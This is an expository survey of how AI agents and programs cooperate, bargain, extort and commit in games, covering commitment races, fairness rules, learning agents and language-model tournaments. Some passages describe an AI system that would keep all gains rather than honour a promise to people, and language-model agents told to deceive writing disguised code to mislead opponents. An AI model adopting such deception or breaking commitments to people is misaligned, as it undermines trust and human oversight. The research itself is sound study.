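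Some theorists therefore expect distant agents to settle on general norms more readily than on bargains with particular partners. A norm of asking before entering someone's territory might appeal to almost any agent that has a territory. An agent could support the norm because it had verified that others who thought it through would support it too. Payor's lemma describes this kind of self-supporting reasoning. But people often break norms they already know, so we can't safely assume that other agents would discover these norms and obey them.

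### Cooperating to gain

An agent that cooperates for these reasons is still pursuing its own goals. An agent that wants only paperclips will cooperate with similar reasoners if that gets it more paperclips. It will defect against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock does the same thing whatever the agent decides.

The agent would cooperate with the rock only if this affected how other players treated the agent. Suppose 10% of the players it might meet are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that also cooperate with rocks. If the agent cooperates with everyone, its average payoff is 3. If it exploits the rocks, it gets 5 from them and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.4.

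This counts against the hope that a powerful AI system would share its gains with people simply because it understood superrationality. People might release such a system in return for a promise of half of everything it later acquires. If they can't tell whether it will keep the promise, and release it because a 50% chance of getting half seems good enough, then their decision doesn't depend on what it later chooses, so it does better by keeping everything. To make the promise worth keeping, they would have to understand the system well enough to release it only if it would share.

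Oesterheld argues that cooperation can extend to some agents that are too weak to repay it. A civilisation that meets a weaker one may gain by sparing it, because doing so is evidence that stronger civilisations will spare weaker ones too. The weaker civilisation must be superrational, since those who cooperate this way lose nothing by excluding agents who don't. The stronger one must also be unsure of its rank. If it knew that it was the strongest of all, it would have no one to fear and so no such reason to spare the weaker one, unless it was updateless or had committed to sparing weaker civilisations before it found out.

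## What happens when agents disagree about fair terms?

Bill and Rose never had to argue about which deal to make, because swapping caps was the obvious one. Ann and Ben, driving at each other in Chicken, have many deals to choose from. Both could swerve and get 3 each. Ann could go straight while Ben swerves, which gives her 5 and him 1, or the reverse. They could also use a random signal to decide who goes straight. If Ann goes straight in a fraction w of their encounters, she averages 1 + 4w and he averages 5 − 4w.

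Suppose each driver submits a program that can verify what the other's program will do. The two programs could make a logical handshake on any of these deals, since every deal gives each driver at least 1, which is the most a driver can get if the other goes straight. Ranking the deals by total payoff doesn't help, because every total is 6. If Ann's program accepts only w = 0.6 and Ben's accepts only w = 0.4, each can prove that the other won't play its part, so they reach no deal even though each predicts the other perfectly.

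### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, a driver can try to make the other swerve by visibly committing to go straight first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this advantage can set off a race to commit first among agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and it gives in to credible threats itself, however unfairly they came about. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control the one that commits later.

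Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If Ben's program reads Ann's code before choosing, it has to work around whatever she has committed to, even if he wrote his program a year before she wrote hers. A program that commits without reading the other's code avoids this. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing while it still knows little.

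The race can end in the worst outcome for everyone, as when two drivers commit without knowing about each other and crash. This can happen even to agents that only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard, so when they meet years later, they go to war.

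Two standard definitions of a fair deal are the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 dollars and get nothing if they can't agree, but Ben has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann 66.67 and Ben 33.33, because the most she could gain is twice the most he could. If each insists on the solution that is better for them, their demands add up to 116.67, which is more than the 100 dollars available.

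Clever agents might foresee this, but Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they are clever enough to do so. He also considers the objection that harmful threats are rare among people. Reputation explains some of this, since a child who hands over his lunch money can expect to lose it again tomorrow. But people also find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can do so by changing its code. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem is a big one.

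Commitment races have no settled solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could escape outside influence by not simulating the other agent until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing what the others have done, but the delay can start new races.

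### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the sum is 100 dollars and Ann, the responder, thinks 50 each is fair. If she accepts any offer, a proposer who knows this will offer her 1 dollar. If she rejects everything below 50, she gets nothing from a proposer who offers 49.99 because he honestly believes it is fair.

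Ann can instead accept unfair offers some of the time. If Ben proposes to keep 60, she accepts with probability just under 5/6. He then averages just under 60 × 5/6 = 50, so he gains nothing by asking for more than she thinks is fair. She still gets 40 most of the time.

The rule appears to go back to Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, who offered it as an informal suggestion rather than a result derived from a theory of rational choice. His version accepts with probability

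(proposer's fair share / share the proposer keeps)^1.01

The exponent makes the proposer's average fall slightly as the offer gets worse. The table compares this with how often people accepted such offers in experiments Yudkowsky cites. Both averages are shares of the whole sum.

| Offer to responder | Rule accepts | Proposer's average under the rule | People accept | Proposer's average with people |
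|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50.0% | 96% | 48.0% |
| 40% | 83% | 49.9% | 79% | 47.4% |
| 30% | 71% | 49.8% | 45% | 31.5% |
| 20% | 62% | 49.8% | 27% | 21.6% |
| 10% | 55% | 49.7% | 20% | 18.0% |

People punish low offers much more than the rule does. Yudkowsky suggests that this could make sense if some responders accept low offers too readily. Suppose most people accept an offer of 30% seven times in ten, so the proposer averages 49%. If more than one responder in 14 accepts that offer nine times in ten, it earns the proposer more on average than an even split, and the other responders have reason to reject it more often. People are also much more willing to accept a low offer when the proposer wasn't allowed to make a higher one, so they seem to object to more than the amount.

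A proposer can use the same rule. If a responder refuses anything below 90 dollars, the proposer can limit offers of 90 dollars to 55% of the time, so that the responder averages no more than 49.50 dollars.

The rule works in Chicken too. If Ann thinks 3 each is fair and Ben has committed to going straight, she can swerve with probability just under 3/5. He then averages just under 3, but they crash in about two encounters out of five. If a crash gave Ben −100 instead of 0, a 2% chance of one would cancel his gain, so she could swerve 98% of the time.

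When both sides demand too much, the rule saves part of the value. A discussion below *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* gives the example of two agents who each demand 60 dollars out of 100. If both insist, they get nothing. The responder thinks the proposer deserves 40, so under the rule it accepts the proposer's demand with probability just under 40/60. The proposer then averages about 40 dollars and the responder about 26.67.

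A commenter there objected that the rule deters a proposer only if he knows about it before he makes his offer. A responder who can make her rule known in advance could also commit to a fixed demand. That is true, but if both sides make fixed demands that add up to more than 100, they both get nothing. Ann also can't calculate 5/6 unless she knows what Ben stands to gain. If she has no idea, the only safe way to avoid rewarding a threat is to refuse it.

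### Two programs with different fairness rules

Yudkowsky had already proposed a version that doesn't involve chance in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two programs play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, which the first program considers fair, and defecting throughout gives them 8 each. The second program offers to defect only once if the first always cooperates, which would give the first 9 and the second 14. If the first program accepts, every program that can read its code will make it the same offer.

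But the first program can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the second 11, because the second would have got 12 from the fair deal. In general, a program can safely accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than under a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised this by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

In reply, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each agent should get what the other thinks is its fair share. If one agent thinks 12 each is fair, and the other thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13, the first gets 11 and the second gets 12. This is better for both than 10 and 11. But under this rule an agent's demand affects only the other's payoff, so the agent loses nothing by exaggerating or threatening to. A small penalty for disagreeing fixes this.

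A short story about logical handshakes illustrates a penalty of this kind. In it, Alice and Bob come from separate civilisations that can't communicate, and each has written a program to act for them.

1. Alice's program has the source code of Bob's, so it simulates a negotiation between copies of the two. Her copy lists the conditions that her real program will check before it acts.
2. Bob's program starts by simulating a different negotiation. The copy of Alice's program in it stops with an error message, because her real program won't act on the result. Bob's program then analyses her code and works out which negotiation her program does depend on.
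3. In that negotiation, Bob's copy sets three conditions. Alice's program must have given it all the relevant information, her program must play its part, and the deal must be fair by Bob's rule.
4. Bob's rule turns out to favour him slightly. In Alice's view, it amounts to offering her 48 dollars out of 100.
5. Alice's program limits Bob's gains to what he allows her. Each side also imposes a penalty of 2 cents on the other, so both are left with 47.98.
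6. The real programs check all the conditions, find that they hold and carry out the deal.

The two sides get 95.96 between them, about 96% of what was available. Alice's rule would have given her 50, and Bob's would have given him 52 by her measure. If Bob's program had offered Alice 50, both would have received 50, so he already has a reason to move towards her rule. The penalty gives Alice a reason to move towards his, because she would gain 2 cents by adopting it. Without the penalty she would have no reason to move, because Bob would hold her to 48 whatever her own rule was. The programs never reconsider their rules, so any change would have to come from Alice and Bob.

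The story assumes that each program can analyse the other completely, and that both can find good joint policies among far too many to search. It also measures both sides' gains in dollars. In general, there is no natural scale for comparing how much two agents value something, and Alice and Bob could also disagree about how to compare their gains.

### What happens without a deal

Each side compares a deal with its fallback, which is what it would get if talks failed. For programs, one reasonable fallback is what they would do if they couldn't read each other's code. In Chicken, that could be the equilibrium in which both players choose at random and each gets about 1.67 on average. Ben would then reject a deal that gave Ann 5 and him 1, so the most Ann could get is about 4.33.

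A fixed fallback can also make threats less useful. If Ann's program won't agree to anything below 1.67, Ben's program can't threaten it into accepting less. But this doesn't guarantee Ann 1.67, because if Ben's program goes straight every time, the best she can do is 1.

Agents can also fight over the fallback itself. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to split their gains from a deal equally. With fallbacks of 1.67 each, both end up with 3. If Ann lowers Ben's fallback to 0 without changing her own, splitting the gains equally gives her about 3.83 and him about 2.17.

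One way to limit this is to negotiate in stages and rule out the most destructive options first. Two countries that have already agreed not to use nuclear weapons face a less frightening outcome if their trade talks fail. Rejecting unfair offers at random is risky at the first stage, because even a 4% chance of war may be too much to risk for a fair peace treaty. A country might do better to accept an unfair peace and recover its losses later, for example by treating them as a debt in the trade talks.

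### When two agents out of three share a rule

Three agents with two actions each can produce eight combinations of actions. If two of them verify that they share a social choice rule, they can act as one player with four joint policies, facing the third agent, which still has two actions.

Suppose three towns share a lake. Cleaning up costs a town 4 and benefits every town, including itself, by 3. A town that cleans alone loses 1, so none does. But if two towns make a logical handshake and both clean, each gets 6 − 4 = 2, even if the third does not.

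The third town gets 6 from this without cleaning, and would get only 5 if it joined in. The other two could refuse to clean unless it does, and it would then prefer joining in for 5 to getting nothing. But if they carried out that threat, each of them would lose 2. Whether they make the threat depends partly on whether their rule includes the third town's welfare or only their own.

### Merging goals

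Agents could go beyond a single deal by handing their decisions to one program that pursues a merged goal. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, a merged goal that respects the preferences they all share must be a weighted sum of their individual goals. Oesterheld's distant agents aimed for the same kind of compromise.

The agents then disagree about the weights instead of the terms. In Chicken, if Ann's payoff gets even slightly more weight than Ben's, she always goes straight and he always swerves. If the weights are equal, every deal whose payoffs add up to 6 is equally good.

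Harsanyi's result also assumes that the agents have the same beliefs. Critch showed in 2017 that if they don't, fixed weights can leave both worse off by their own estimates. Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that will spend tomorrow working for one of them. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. Tossing a coin gives each a 50% chance of getting the robot. If the robot works for Ann when it rains and for Ben when it doesn't, Ann sees an 80% chance of getting it and Ben sees a 60% chance, so both prefer this to the coin toss.

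In general, the weight on each agent's goal has to change in proportion to how likely that agent thought the observed events were:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the agent gave to what happened

If Ann and Ben start with equal weights and it rains, the new weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so Ann has two thirds of the total. After five rainy days with the same forecasts, the ratio is 32 to 1, and Ben's goal has about 3% of the weight. Ben accepted this arrangement because he expected to be right. By now he would rather cancel it, so the merger works only if it is binding. If they had exchanged evidence until their forecasts agreed, as Aumann expected people to do, the weights would have stayed the same.

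A merger also gives agents a reason to misstate their goals. According to Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can both always reach a Pareto optimal outcome and remove the incentive to lie about goals. Yudkowsky designed his acceptance rule in response. It gives up some of the gains to avoid rewarding agents for lying.

### When one side has something to hide

Agents may also fail to agree because one of them has private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which two countries, North and South, are close to war over territory. North doesn't know whether South's army is strong or weak.

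Suppose a strong South would win 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, and that each side would lose a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. A strong South accepts no less than 70% of the territory, while a weak one accepts as little as 20%. If North thinks the two are equally likely, offering 70% guarantees peace and leaves North with 30%. Offering 20% leaves North with 80% if South is weak, but leads to a war worth only 10% to North if South is strong, so North gets 45% on average. North therefore makes the low offer, and they go to war whenever South is strong. If North had known South was strong, it could have offered 75% and kept 25%, which is better for both than fighting.

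South could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. North won't launch a sneak attack while it has to guess which of two locations is weak, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it will attack once it knows. South therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though South could have proved its strength.

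Conditional disclosure solves this. South submits a program that reveals its secrets only if North's program is committed to the agreed split and to not attacking the weak point. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes North. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least what it could get if the others shared their information with each other, told it nothing and acted to minimize its payoff. Programs in earlier work, which had no disclosure, could sustain only deals in which no agent would gain by lying about its private information. That limit doesn't apply here because an agent can withhold its information but can't lie about it.

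The proof first uses programs that recognise one another exactly, like CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton then adapt Oesterheld's grounded FairBot so that it discloses information and plays its part with programs that do the same. A shared random signal determines when the programs stop simulating, so the process ends even with more than two players. When ε, the chance of cooperating outright, is 1%, no player can gain more than about 2% of the game's largest payoff by submitting a different program.

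Reading a program's code may reveal secrets the program is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing the secrets separately from the code that makes decisions. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what each program would do. If a copy tried to pass on a secret that the other side's program had refused to disclose, the environment would delete its contents.

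They acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for this, and that separately trained neural networks may not be able to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also argues that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. The theorem also doesn't determine which deal the countries reach. If South has a strong army, it prefers any share above 70% to war, and North prefers keeping any share above 10% to war. But if South's program accepts no less than 85% and North's gives up no more than 75%, South's secrets stay hidden and the two countries fight.

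## Do learning agents come to cooperate by modelling each other?

FairBot cooperates because its programmer wrote it to do so. A reinforcement learner starts by acting more or less at random and gradually does more of whatever earns it reward. If Bill and Rose each train such a learner by having the two play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, both usually learn to defect, even though repeated play makes steady cooperation possible.

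### Why independent learners defect

Suppose each learner remembers only the previous round. Its strategy then consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These probabilities are random at first, so what Rose's learner does next hardly depends on what Bill's has just done. Bill's learner earns more by defecting and loses little future cooperation, so it learns to defect more often, and Rose's does the same. Once both nearly always defect, a learner that tries cooperating alone earns less.

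Tit-for-tat would get them out of this, because a learner facing it gains by cooperating. But Rose's learner has little reason to adopt tit-for-tat. The main benefit would come from how Bill's learner changed in response, and Rose's learner treats Bill's as a fixed part of its environment.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of these independent or "naive" learners. In each round, both players scored −1 if they cooperated and −2 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 0 and the cooperator −3. The learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round.

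### Shaping what the other learns

Foerster and colleagues' own method, LOLA, was an early attempt to fix this. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two learners' strategies and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner changes it to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

Δθ₂ is the change the partner is about to make to its strategy, and η sets its size. The partner learns from how the LOLA agent treats it, so Δθ₂ depends on the LOLA agent's strategy, θ₁. This lets the LOLA agent work out which changes to θ₁ would teach the partner to cooperate. Returning cooperation for cooperation is one way to teach it. Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and earned an average reward of −1.06.

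The table shows what the learner on the left averaged in a separate comparison.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning whichever partner it meets, so a designer who cares only about their own agent's reward would choose LOLA. A more elaborate version, designed for a partner that uses LOLA, did slightly worse against LOLA than LOLA did against itself. But Foerster and colleagues tried only methods that improve by small steps, and left open whether a wider search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

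LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner about to take one step of known size, and it uses the partner's payoffs. In its basic form, it also reads the partner's strategy directly. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without this access in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's strategies from behaviour.

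When two LOLA agents meet, each is also wrong about how the other learns. Each expects to shape its partner without being shaped in return, which *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour. *COLA* proposes a method meant to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) describes another repair, which blends LOLA with a more stable learning rule. Other researchers dropped the explicit formula and let an agent watch its partner learn over many games, but they then had to divide the agents into fast, naive learners and slower ones that shape them.

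### Training against a mixed crowd

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that agents can learn to cooperate without any of this machinery. Their agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. In each round, both agents scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other scored −1. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random numbers like those above. Learners weren't told which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from the moves so far.

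They tried two learning methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that reinforces actions that turn out better than expected and treats other agents as part of the environment. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action. It then adjusts the network's prediction of its own move:

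new probability ∝ predicted probability × exp(β × estimated payoff)

Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01, so if one action looks 10 points better than the other, its odds rise by only about 11%. But the network then trains on these games and learns to predict the improved behaviour, so the next adjustment starts from that behaviour.

With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues ran each condition with ten random seeds. They also ran two variations, and in both the learners ended up defecting:

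- They told each agent whom it faced, by giving it either a fixed opponent's five numbers or a signal that the opponent was another learner.
- They removed the fixed strategies, so that the agents trained only against other learners. For PPI, they also replaced the games used to prepare the network with random moves.

The effect of the labels is surprising because the programs in Duclaux and colleagues' model could cooperate only once they had enough information about each other. But an agent can't tell from the label "another learner" what that learner will do. The label only removes the need to identify the other agent as a learner by watching it, and the habit of watching and adapting turned out to be what led to cooperation.

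### How extortion turns into cooperation

Weis and colleagues examined the parts of the process separately to see why. They tested an explanation that Meulemans and others proposed in 2025 for agents built to shape each other's learning.

They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify the type of opponent within a single game and switch to the best response. Its network didn't change during the game, so it adapted using only its record of earlier moves. Researchers call this in-context learning.

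An agent that adapts like this is open to extortion. In this game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. Suppose Ann cooperates 80% of the time after Ben has cooperated and never after he has defected. Each time Ben cooperates, he loses 1 point and gains an average of 1.6 (0.8 × 2) in the next round, so his best response is to cooperate every time. He then averages 0.6 points per round and Ann averages 1.2. If Ben is good at finding his best response, he will settle into this unequal arrangement on his own.

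When Weis and colleagues froze their adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to take the larger share. With PPI, it earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With A2C, it earned about 1.25, but its play was irregular, and it may have found a weakness specific to the frozen agent.

Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Ann and Ben illustrate why this might lead to cooperation. If both use the 80% rule and start by cooperating, their cooperation soon dies out, and each earns about 5 points over 100 rounds. If Ann starts returning Ben's cooperation every time, she earns about 8 and he earns about 11. She therefore has an incentive to change, even though he gains more. Ben has the same incentive, and if both always return cooperation, each earns 100. In the experiment, each agent's pressure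 made the other more cooperative within a game, and training between games then strengthened the change.

This last step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extorting A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. In the full experiment, the fixed strategies help by giving agents a constant reason to stay adaptive. Partway through training, both kinds of learner still tried to extort each other at the start of a game but became more cooperative as the game went on.

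### Pressure instead of shared aims

Albarracin and colleagues got agents to cooperate by making them care about each other, which meant that the agents no longer faced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Weis and colleagues' agents still face one, because neither gives any weight to its partner's payoff. Their goals align in the sense that they reach a joint policy both accept, but they accept it because each can lower the other's payoff for defecting.

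The agents therefore cooperate only with partners that pressure them to. They mostly defected once they had identified an opponent whose fixed strategy didn't resemble tit-for-tat, so they would probably exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally. The frozen agent also got unfavourable terms, because it could adapt during a game but could no longer learn from one game to the next. Equal terms may therefore require both agents to be able to resist extortion. A learner that improves much faster than its partner might keep extorting it, though Weis and colleagues didn't test such a pair.

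Weis and colleagues' evidence comes from one game with two players and two actions, played by tiny networks with a memory of 128 numbers. They expect the result to carry over to large language models, which already learn in context and are trained on very varied data, but they didn't train any.

### Agents that predict themselves

PPI is a practical approximation of a theory that several of the same researchers had published a few months earlier in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). Most theories of learning put the agent outside the world it is trying to predict. It has beliefs about how its surroundings respond to its actions, but not about its own strategy. The "embedded" agent in this theory instead considers many possible universes, each of which specifies what everyone in it will do, including the agent itself. It updates its beliefs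 after each of its own actions as well as after each observation. Its own choice can therefore be evidence about what a similar agent will choose, as in superrationality.

In one of their examples, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but don't know that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so neither has any reason to reward or punish the other. Each starts with a probability α that its partner is an exact copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the partner's strategy was drawn at random from a large set. If both have defected in every round so far, the probability that they are copies becomes

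α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

where m is the chance that a randomly drawn strategy would have defected every time. The probability rises because a single strategy explains both records if they are copies, while two separate strategies would both have to fit by luck.

Suppose α is 10% and each round of defection rules out half of the remaining strategies, which would have cooperated in that round. After three rounds, m is 1/8 and the agents put the chance that they are copies at 47%. After four rounds, they put it at 64%. With Weis and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and a copy's matching cooperation raises it by 2, so cooperating is better once this chance is above one half. The agents therefore defect four times and cooperate from then on.

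The agents may also never start cooperating. If a fifth of all strategies would defect forever, m can't fall below 0.2, the probability stays below 36%, and both agents keep defecting. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, since the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of one with two different agents. This argument supports cooperation between copies more strongly than between agents that only have something in common.

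### Subjective embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues call the outcome a subjective embedded equilibrium. In it, each agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how other agents' choices correlate with its own, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens.

The difference from a Nash equilibrium lies in what an agent expects if it does something else.

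| Equilibrium | What an agent assumes about the others if it changes its own choice | Can identical agents cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Their strategies stay the same. | No |
| Subjective embedded | Their choices may change too, according to its own beliefs. | Yes |
| Embedded | Their choices may change too, according to an account that all the agents share. | Yes |

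If Bill believes that Rose will cooperate exactly when he does, cooperating is his best choice. If she believes the same about him, both cooperate, and neither sees anything that proves them wrong. A correlated equilibrium doesn't allow this, because each player assumes that changing their own choice won't change the other's, just as a driver who runs a red light doesn't expect the other driver to stop as a result.

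But nothing that happens proves them right, either, because Bill never defects and so never finds out what Rose would have done. Two strangers who wrongly believed that their choices always matched would also be in a subjective embedded equilibrium. The concept can justify bad habits in the same way, such as the penny player never daring to depart from heads, heads, tails. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any fixed, non-random strategy looks optimal under some set of beliefs. They warn that embedded agents may be especially prone to this, because such an agent can treat its own departure from routine as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

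In repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, embedded agents that plan optimally come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided their beliefs contain a grain of truth. If they also start with the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues construct an idealised predictor that meets the grain-of-truth condition. It is an open problem whether real networks, which learn from batches of past games instead of updating exact probabilities, can be trained to predict this way.

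Weis and colleagues connect the theory to their experiment by proving that if PPI agents converge and their networks predict perfectly, their behaviour is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. But constant mutual defection can also be such an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't explain why their agents cooperated. Extortion explains the cooperation better. It works through the next round's payoffs, which the identical agents in Meulemans and colleagues' example ignore.

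## How do language-model agents treat one another, and whom can their cooperation harm?

Weis and colleagues expect large language models to learn cooperation the way their tiny networks did. Without training any models, researchers can already study how language models treat one another, because a model can read the rules of a game and choose a move. It can also write a program to play on its behalf, as Bill and Rose did.

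### Models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, 2025) first checked whether language models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 88% correctly when the code had no comments or revealing class names. It still answered 84% correctly after the researchers replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string.

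They then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, write programs to play each other. The programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the coin game that Foerster and colleagues used. Each match lasted ten rounds, and each agent wrote ten programs in turn, reading its opponent's previous program before writing the next. The programs could also read each other's current code during a match.

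The researchers gave the agents one of three aims. Some aimed only to maximise their own score. Others aimed to do so as cooperatively as they could, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. The rest could mislead the opponent whenever doing so helped them.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead. All three types scored best against cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation of cooperative agents as moderate, and the deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents.

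One deceptive agent planned to write a program that looked one move ahead and disguise it as a simple rule, using harmless-sounding names and a decoy function. The finished program used one of the harmless names but left out the decoy, so anyone who read the code carefully could see what it did.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on short programs similar to tit-for-tat, which respond to an opponent's moves instead of its code. Repeated play may explain much of their cooperation, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether language models would achieve logical cooperation in a single encounter.

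The same problem affects a smaller test, in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the instructions also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, which would produce the same pattern.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which agents with higher scores became more common. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. Both developers have since released newer models, so these results may not apply to current ones.

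### A coalition that punishes generosity

In Glass's tournament, Claude Opus 4.6 applied public strategies instead of writing them. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, later judged the same 81 pairings and matched its judgments on 79 and 78 of them, respectively, so the result depended little on which model judged.

Cooperation coalition, the strategy that finished second, shows how agents can cooperate at others' expense. It shares only with strategies that are cooperative but not "overly generous". It takes everything from strategies that never share, and from strategies that share with those that never share. Seven of the nine strategies shared with it, and it shared with three. Its total was 59.01, just behind the winner's 59.06, while the strategy that always shares got 48.08.

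The third-placed strategy, Chivalry, treats each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares. It therefore takes from another strategy, Cooperation coalition, which takes from it in return. Both are meant to reward cooperation, but they conflict over how to treat a third party.

Glass simulated populations from 2,000 random starting mixes, with strong selection for higher payoffs. In about 80% of them, Cooperation coalition survived and the strategy that always shares died out. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected the strategy that always shares. In both cases the survivors cooperated with each other almost all the time, so one couldn't tell from their rate of cooperation whether they had driven out the strategy that always shares. These figures depend on which nine strategies entered.

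### Does more reasoning mean less cooperation?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary models from the same developers. The models played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which four players choose whether to put money into a pot that is doubled and split equally among them. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

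| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96 | 93 |

The drop in cooperation varied greatly between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without extra reasoning. Extra reasoning also reduced cooperation within a single model. GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when Li and Shirado made it work through 15 steps before deciding.

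Defecting scores higher in a single round, so these models weren't necessarily reasoning badly. Repeated play is more revealing. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents outscored GPT-4o agents, but groups with more o1 agents scored lower overall. The researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, so o1 had less reason to build a reputation.

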